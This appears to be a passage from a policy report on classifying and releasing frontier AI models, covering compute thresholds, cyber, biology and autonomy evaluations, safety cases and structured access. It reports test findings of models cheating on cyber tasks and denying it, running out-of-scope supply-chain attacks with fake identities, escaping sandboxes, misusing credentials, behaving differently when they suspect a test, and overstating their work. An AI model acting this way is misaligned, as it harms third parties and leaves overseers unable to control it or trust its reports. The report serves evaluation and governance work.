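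The table below applies these criteria to invented systems. The ratings are judgements, because the criteria have no numerical cut-offs. The last column shows how a rule based only on the EU's 10^25 figure would classify the underlying model.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Domain | Usage and safety | Tier | Over 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No (7 × 10^23) |
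| Coding agent, with staff approving each stage | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes (4 × 10^25) |
| The same agent, working overnight with authority to change live systems | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes (4 × 10^25) |
| Model that finds unknown software flaws, with a researcher approving each stage | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | No (2 × 10^24) |

The tutoring chatbot runs on a small model that explains school mathematics and can't act outside the conversation. It belongs in Tier 1 if its maker can show that it is safe. A regulator could put it in Tier 2 until the maker does so.

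The company's coding agent can move up a tier without any change to its model. It is a Tier 2 development tool while staff approve each stage. Once the company lets it work overnight and alter live systems, its autonomy alone can put it in Tier 3. A rule based on compute would leave it in the same tier, because the compute figure doesn't change.

The flaw-finding model is a small model specialized for security, with about 30 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training used about a fifth of the compute that would trigger the EU presumption, so a compute rule would cover the coding agent's larger model but not this one. The four axes put it in Tier 3 because it can find unknown flaws, even with a researcher approving each stage.

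A compute threshold can also be too strict. Suppose the tutor's maker switched to an old model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which newer and smaller models now match in ability. Under the compute rule, the old model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Toh and Jain's proposal partly shares this problem, because it lets compute set a minimum rating without saying how much compute implies which tier. But they want tests of dangerous abilities to count most in separating Tier 2 from Tier 3, which should keep the old model out of Tier 3.

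Setting the tier by the highest rating stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with a harmless stated purpose. But it also puts a system rated 2 on every axis in the same tier as one rated 2 on a single axis and lower on the rest, even though Toh and Jain themselves say that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse or malfunction.

### Where classification goes wrong

**Training compute can understate a model's capability.** California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which "think" for longer before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Part of its ability came from computation after a user asked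 a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also open to dispute. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear whether the computing used to write that data should count. It is also unclear how to count a training run that fails and is restarted from an earlier point. Companies have an incentive to choose counting methods that keep their models under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also gradually covers models that are no longer exceptional.

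**Tools and scaffolding add ability after the assessment.** Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and ways to check its work. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvements "non-model gains" and distinguish three main kinds:

- *Inference gains* come from more computing while the model works. With one such method, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed on a par with OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model.
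- *Systems gains* come from scaffolding and adaptation to a narrow task. Google DeepMind connected a model to a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, which the paper describes as the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown flaw.
- *Asset gains* come from something the original testers didn't have, such as secret government data on software flaws.

Outsiders can get many of these gains at a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

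One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and many of the most impressive demonstrations did use leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing the model remains necessary. They worry that more people can reach a dangerous level as ordinary models improve, even if the best models set the upper limit. They suggest that developers assess what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and reassess when new techniques appear. OpenAI's framework already treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and requires a new assessment after some changes, such as letting customers adapt a model or releasing its weights. That helps with changes OpenAI makes, but the company must find out for itself what outsiders have built.

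**The developer evaluates its own model.** At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results, while it stands to earn money from a release. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so a developer has considerable room to interpret the results.

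The developer can also change the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. According to ConductAtlas, the old version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, since a model could help a competent team considerably without being able to replace the world's best scientists.

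Missing evidence can bias the result too. Gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make developers more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, and recommends intermediate warning levels. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach counters this bias because uncertainty leads to more controls, but the company can still decide when its doubts are serious enough to trigger them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 framework commits the company to little because it doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

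Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning tiers. Developers can act quickly, but no independent party verifies their decisions. Legislators can set binding thresholds, but these are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would check the developer's evidence and certify the tier. This body would still need developers to disclose what they find, and it would need to reassess a system when its tools or permissions change, as the overnight coding agent shows.

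## Testing what the model can do

Decisions about tighter control depend on what testers have measured, and testers measure each kind of ability differently. They test cyber ability by having a model attack a practice network, biology mostly with exam questions and design problems, and autonomy by how long a task the model can finish. Every result applies to one version of a model, with a particular set of tools and computing budget, and with its safeguards either on or off.

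### Cyber ability: attacks on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest without help.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected partners, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

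Ten attempts with each version are too few to establish that the true success rate doubled. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that a result does not rule out by the usual statistical standard. The exact interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so both versions could have a true success rate of 45%. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, and a single attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

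AISI did have other evidence of improvement. The newer version also finished a second practice network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had got stuck. AISI concludes that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name. If a developer tests an early version and releases a later one, the test results only partly apply to the released model.

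Whether the newer version was better hardly matters to the decision to restrict Mythos Preview, because an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and even at 7%, ten attempts give about even odds. A real attacker might not get so many tries, because a failed attempt can alert the victim. The Last Ones had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. That is enough to justify controlling who uses the model, but a bank with a good security team can't use it to judge how much danger it is in.

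AISI tried to fill this gap with a harder network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with three separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. The model had to get an administrator's password hash from the research zone. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that can itself be used to log in.

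Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These samples are also small, but 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% under the test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the price would deter few attackers.

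The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. According to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it expects the models can do more than it has described. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve their performance.

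Both points are right, which makes it hard to estimate the risk to a real company from this result. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The result is strong evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's High level, which includes automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A test on one network can't show that it has reached the Critical level, whose definition refers to many critical systems.

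Haigh also said, citing AISI, that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and he expected some open-weight models to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. People deciding whether to restrict access can use that lag as a rough estimate of how much time a restriction will give defenders.

### Cyber ability: flaws in real software

Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, or about 1,639, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, found 78.3%, according to Anthropic. Because the test is so large, the margin of error for Mythos 5.2 is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, and the improvement is plainly not luck.

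Even with a large sample, a model may partly be remembering published flaws from its training, a concern that led OpenAI to write a new test for Astra. A rediscovery rate also doesn't show how many false alarms a security team would have to sort through.

Some evidence from defenders suggests that the skill carries over to unknown flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities in scans of the Firefox browser as Mythos 5.1 did. Mozilla has worked closely with Anthropic all year, so this is a partner's account, not an independent trial. Still, the flaws were in software that hundreds of millions of people have used. The result is a good reason to give the model to people who maintain such software, but it isn't relevant to whether everyone else should have it.

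Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws in its challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. Sol did about as well on the medium challenges as on the easy ones, which suggests that what people consider easy may not be easy for a model. This is a reason to be careful with any threshold that depends on the difficulty of a task.

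Comparisons between companies need even more care. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks. A regulator therefore could not fairly use the gap to restrict one model more than the other.

### Biology: exams, designs and one trial with novices

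Testers cannot responsibly have a model help someone make a biological weapon, so they use substitute tests, each of which leaves out part of the work of making one.

Exams measure a model's knowledge. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses a set of virology questions as part of its evidence on CB-1, the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A low score would be fairly reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the subject can't teach it. Current models score high, but that doesn't show whether a reader could carry out their advice with real equipment.

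Design tests measure a skill that matters more to experts. On Anthropic's binder-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. So Opus 5.5, which Anthropic offers more widely, did better than Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from the previous generation. On this evidence, the safeguards on Opus matter about as much as the vetting of Mythos customers.

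The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

A trial like this measures whether people get further at the bench with a model than without one, which the exams can't measure. It found no sign that AI helped people finish, but only about four people finished in one group and five in the other. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to about 12%.

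The long sequence also makes a model's help hard to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that five tasks each succeed 55% of the time. About 5% of people would complete all five. If a model raised the success rate on each task to 65%, about 12% would finish, a large increase to anyone worried about weapons. A trial with 153 people would miss that increase about two times in three. Someone can also get help with one procedure and still fail the sequence, which may be why the British government could also announce that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach.

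Even a much larger trial would have cleared only the models it used. Cyber testing shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. No model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview did in April 2026, so a tester who ran it in mid-2025 would have reported that models couldn't take over a simulated network on their own, which was false less than a year later. Biology may move more slowly, because cells still take just as long to grow and a model can't give a novice manual skill. But a later model may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, or may point out a problem that the novice didn't know to ask about.

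No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The null result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices can do, but it is a poor reason to remove biological safeguards from a 2026 model. It also doesn't apply to trained scientists, who are the concern of Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards for everyone would need a new trial with its current model, and would probably replace that model before the trial ended.

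### Autonomy: the time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures autonomy by a model's time horizon. Its staff assemble software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They run the model on all of them and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. One way to write the curve is

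p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person would need, p is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The hours are always human hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon may do the work in 40 minutes.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces METR's estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate this length, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones METR had.

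AISI had the same difficulty with a set of cyber tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its scores low enough to measure.

The curve shows why six successes aren't informative. With k at 1, a model with a 48-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 12-hour tasks, and one with a 108-hour horizon would succeed at 90%. The weaker model would complete six such tasks in a row 26% of the time and the stronger one 53% of the time, so six successes would be unsurprising from either.

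METR has since added longer tasks. The full title of its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take less than a year for models to catch up with a set of tasks eight times as long as today's best model can finish.

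Making the tasks longer doesn't address the complaint that they are too tidy. METR needs work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but much office work involves other people and changing goals, and has no agreed answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research, and that the gap is growing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

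This is a serious objection to using the time horizon to forecast when AI will replace researchers. It offers less reassurance about misuse, because breaking into a server is the kind of task a computer can score. Scores on realistic work are also rising. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

A time horizon can justify applying the controls meant for long-running agents, but not letting a model work unsupervised for that long. A company that lets an agent alter its live systems overnight will want something like 99% reliability. On the curve with a 12-hour horizon and k at 1, the model reaches 99% only on tasks that would take a person about seven minutes. The curve may be wrong so far from its midpoint, but on any plausible version, the tasks a model completes 99% of the time are much shorter than those it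 completes half the time. The horizon also doesn't distinguish between an agent that gives up without causing damage and one that deletes the customer database.

### Does the model stay within its task?

An agent can finish its task by doing something that nobody authorised. Testers measure this separately, and their results vary enormously with the situation.

In July 2026, AISI said that every model it had examined sometimes cheated on cyber tests. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they often failed to admit it.

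AISI's next test simulated an opportunity for a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder corrupts software to reach everyone who builds on it. The models were supposed to run a limited security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra made up identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this behavior, and everything happened inside the simulation.

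AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. This helped, but Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This suggests that companies deploying agents are better off refusing a request for permission than sending a vague automatic answer.

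OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion about the same two models, saying in its safety documentation that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It based this partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra, or about 6 per 10,000 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's flags included using a service's password to read Slack messages and changing a script to bypass a safeguard on live systems. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

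The two findings are compatible because OpenAI simulated ordinary work, where attacking a stranger's software seldom helps, while AISI built a situation in which it would. Astra may well be the better-behaved model for routine coding and the worse-behaved one for security testing. Buyers should rely on whichever test is closer to their intended use. A security firm that wants an agent to probe its clients' networks should give more weight to AISI's 29.2% than to the tens of thousands of uneventful coding tasks.

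Anthropic tested a different temptation. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 problems, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security reports how often each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
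| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With so many scenarios, the fall from 39% to 3.1% can't be chance. Mythos 5.2 is also the best of the five at finding flaws, which suggests that training can greatly reduce this behaviour even as a model becomes more capable. Escapes have also happened in less artificial conditions. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have reached, an incident the company rated as low severity.

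### When a model suspects a test

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of their improvement in the sandbox test could come from recognising that it was a test.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 identified 90% of the scenarios as possible tests and never broke out in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it broke out in 31% of the rest. The 90% is invented, and the true figure could be low enough to make no difference. But predicting behavior in real use from the test score requires some estimate of that figure.

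Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction, and AISI names this as the main limitation of its supply-chain test. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because no real developer will be harmed, so the 29.2% figure could be too high. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same attack outside a simulation.

Testers can make their scenarios look more like everyday work and compare test results with records of the model's behavior in actual use. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can look for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. This works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do. Anthropic also uses outside testing, research into the model's internal workings, and transcripts of its own staff using the model. AISI built its simulation from what it knew about past incidents,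 and says it is still an open problem to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### From results to a release decision

Someone has to argue from a model's test scores to a conclusion about a particular release, and a safety case is a way of writing that argument down. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power have used them for a long time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developers of advanced models, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

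ARI's *After Mythos*, from a US policy group, breaks a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and remaining uncertainties. The last part is what a list of benchmark scores usually lacks. Imagine that a developer wants to let vetted security firms use a model like GPT-6 Astra on their clients' networks. It could make any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
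|---|---|---|
| The model can't take over a defended network | GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, but both Astra models solved it | None worth arguing about; the claim fails for Astra |
| The safeguards stop people from misusing it | AISI's testers needed hours, up from minutes, to find a general way round one model's safeguards | AISI found some way round every system it tested |
| The agent keeps to the agreed targets | Few serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work | 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulation, which is closer to the proposed use |
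| Staff would notice and stop an attack in time | Tests of how well monitors detect bad behaviour | The model may act differently when it suspects a test |

The claim that the model can't take over a network would have been enough by itself, because a harmless model needs no safeguards or monitors. Once that claim fails, the developer has to rely on the other three together. If safeguards and monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets through both. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to pass the safeguards may fool the monitor too, so the real figure could be higher. The evidence that the model stays on target is also weak in this example. A reasonable decision might be to allow the release only on isolated copies of clients' networks, and to ask for a new test on that set-up before going further.

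On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this discipline earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error on tasks. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour, and ideally would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unfamiliar behaviour.

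A safety case written only at release would come too late to prevent harm like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began when agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers, though OpenAI still makes the judgement itself.

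OpenAI has already dropped one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, even though AISI's pre-release tests had found the supply-chain attacks. Both decisions may be defensible, since safeguards block those attacks in the public product, but outsiders can't tell from them how much misbehavior in tests would lead OpenAI to hold back a model.

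A published safety case would make that easier to judge, provided it stated in advance which result would make the developer stop. Otherwise, a company could decide to release a model and then write the argument for it. For this reason, ARI wants independent evaluators to check the claims. It also points out that a safety case governs only the developer's own decisions, not methods that spread through published research or rivals who copy a model from its outputs. OpenAI has since suggested common checks that several laboratories would have to pass at agreed thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the threshold would lie or what a developer would have to show to pass.

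## Choosing the form of release

After testing a model, a developer must decide who may use it and in what form. It can keep the model to itself, supply it to selected organisations, accept applicants who pass a check, offer the public a version with stronger safeguards, or let anyone download it.

### From no release to downloadable weights

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Controls the developer keeps | Example |
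|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | All of them | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer picks | Choice of every user, contracts, security requirements, records of use, power to cut a user off | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Vetted applicants | Anyone who applies and passes a check | Entry criteria, records of use, power to cut a user off | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
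| Public version with stronger safeguards | Anyone | Filters on dangerous subjects, monitoring, power to close accounts | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| General interface | Anyone | Ordinary refusals, monitoring, power to change or withdraw the model | Claude Opus 4.6, which has no filters that block cyber requests |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers | None over copies people already have | GLM-5.2 |

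The developer loses some control with each step down the table. It can vet every partner it picks itself, but if it takes applications, it can only set criteria and check that applicants meet them. Once a model is public, the developer has to rely on filters that screen requests by their content.

The developer can reverse every step except the last. This is a good reason to start with a narrow release when test results leave doubt, although defenders go without the model in the meantime.

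A model can cause harm even when the company keeps it internal, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Toh and Jain therefore set an upper limit on their top tier, the "Capability Boundary", above which they say nobody should build or deploy a system under any form of access.

A customer can also get the results of a model's work without using the model directly, an arrangement that doesn't fit a single category in the table. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and tracks whether the company fixes them. It now runs on Mythos 5.2, and Help Net Security reports that customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use the scanner even if they haven't joined the verification programme for security workers. A scanner is much less useful to an intruder than a model that takes any instruction, though an intruder could presumably use it to scan somebody else's published code.

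### Structured access

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing smaller versions before the largest. A staged release gives the developer time to watch for misuse, but the developer cannot take back a version once it is published. With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights and let approved users send requests over the internet.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned such arrangements into a general method. Software is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use it without giving them a copy.

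Governing a high-capability model takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a trained refusal, or part of the procedure around it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medical material from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls.

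Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a dual-use system doesn't work, because no amount of information allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, often gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't generate any text or found substitute code online and had the complete system.

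The argument has held up well, but hosting a model protects it less than it seemed to in 2022. Through distillation, someone can train a second model on the hosted model's answers without access to its weights. The second model can gain many of the first one's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens to Claude on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. It estimates that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%.

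### Promote, manage or deny

Structured access mainly aims to prevent dangerous uses. Differential access, a related strategy for cyber capabilities, also aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It includes three approaches to access, without sharp boundaries between them.

A developer *promotes* access to low-risk abilities. It may publish the weights, pay for adoption, or seek out defenders who would otherwise never try the tool. It *manages* access to riskier abilities by giving vetted users more access than the public. It *denies access by default* to the most dangerous abilities, with exceptions for a few defenders. An ability belongs in this last group if it would give a small criminal gang the powers of a state, or would find and exploit flaws so fast that the usual process for reporting and fixing them broke down.

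Several factors decide where an ability goes:

- **How skilled the model is.** UK AISI's scale runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that scores 5 at breaking in and 2 at detecting intruders counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the level that users actually reach.
- **What the skill is good for.** A model that finds flaws is most useful to companies that write software, while one that spots intruders is more useful to a national emergency response team.
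- **Who would receive it.** The developer looks at whether an organisation could use the ability well and protect it from theft, and at how many others depend on that organisation.
- **What else is available.** If open-weight models can already do the same thing, withholding it mostly deprives defenders.

Under managed access, an operating system maker might get the model with almost no safeguards. A small security firm could use it to write a demonstration attack, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get a version that blocks dual-use cyber work.

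Some defenders get help even under denial by default. If nobody had access, defenders would be unprepared for a hostile state that built or stole a similar model. The model's owner could also run test attacks for hospitals or water companies and send them a list of weaknesses without giving them access to the model.

The strategy uses skill as a stand-in for danger, but it gives no formula for deciding at what level managing access should give way to denying it. Its test of who can use an ability safely also counts against schools, clinics and water utilities, which are often the easiest targets. To compensate, the strategy proposes favouring recipients whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos Preview on much the same basis.

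### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software and open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, and said it would donate $4 million to open-source security groups.

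Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

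Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects suggests how reliable such counts are. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. If 62.4% of the partners' total also deserved it, about 6,200 serious flaws would remain, still a large number for about a month.

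Anthropic and its partners supplied all of these figures. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, instead used public records of disclosed flaws to compare Glasswing firms, mainly with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, publishing about 36 more flaws per firm each month than before. They disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix the flaws people reported to them.

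Mosk also found that attackers didn't benefit from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 each time, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.56% without any attack being prevented. The result is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Some prevented attacks may only show up later, because an intruder next year can't find a flaw that a firm fixes today.

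The comparison may be confounded, because Anthropic chose the partners and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk checked it against large firms outside China and found similar declines in the exploited share. His study can't show whether customers installed the fixes.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they include providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and that each had to meet security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, at least about a thousand times the programme's roughly 200 members.

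### One model under two names

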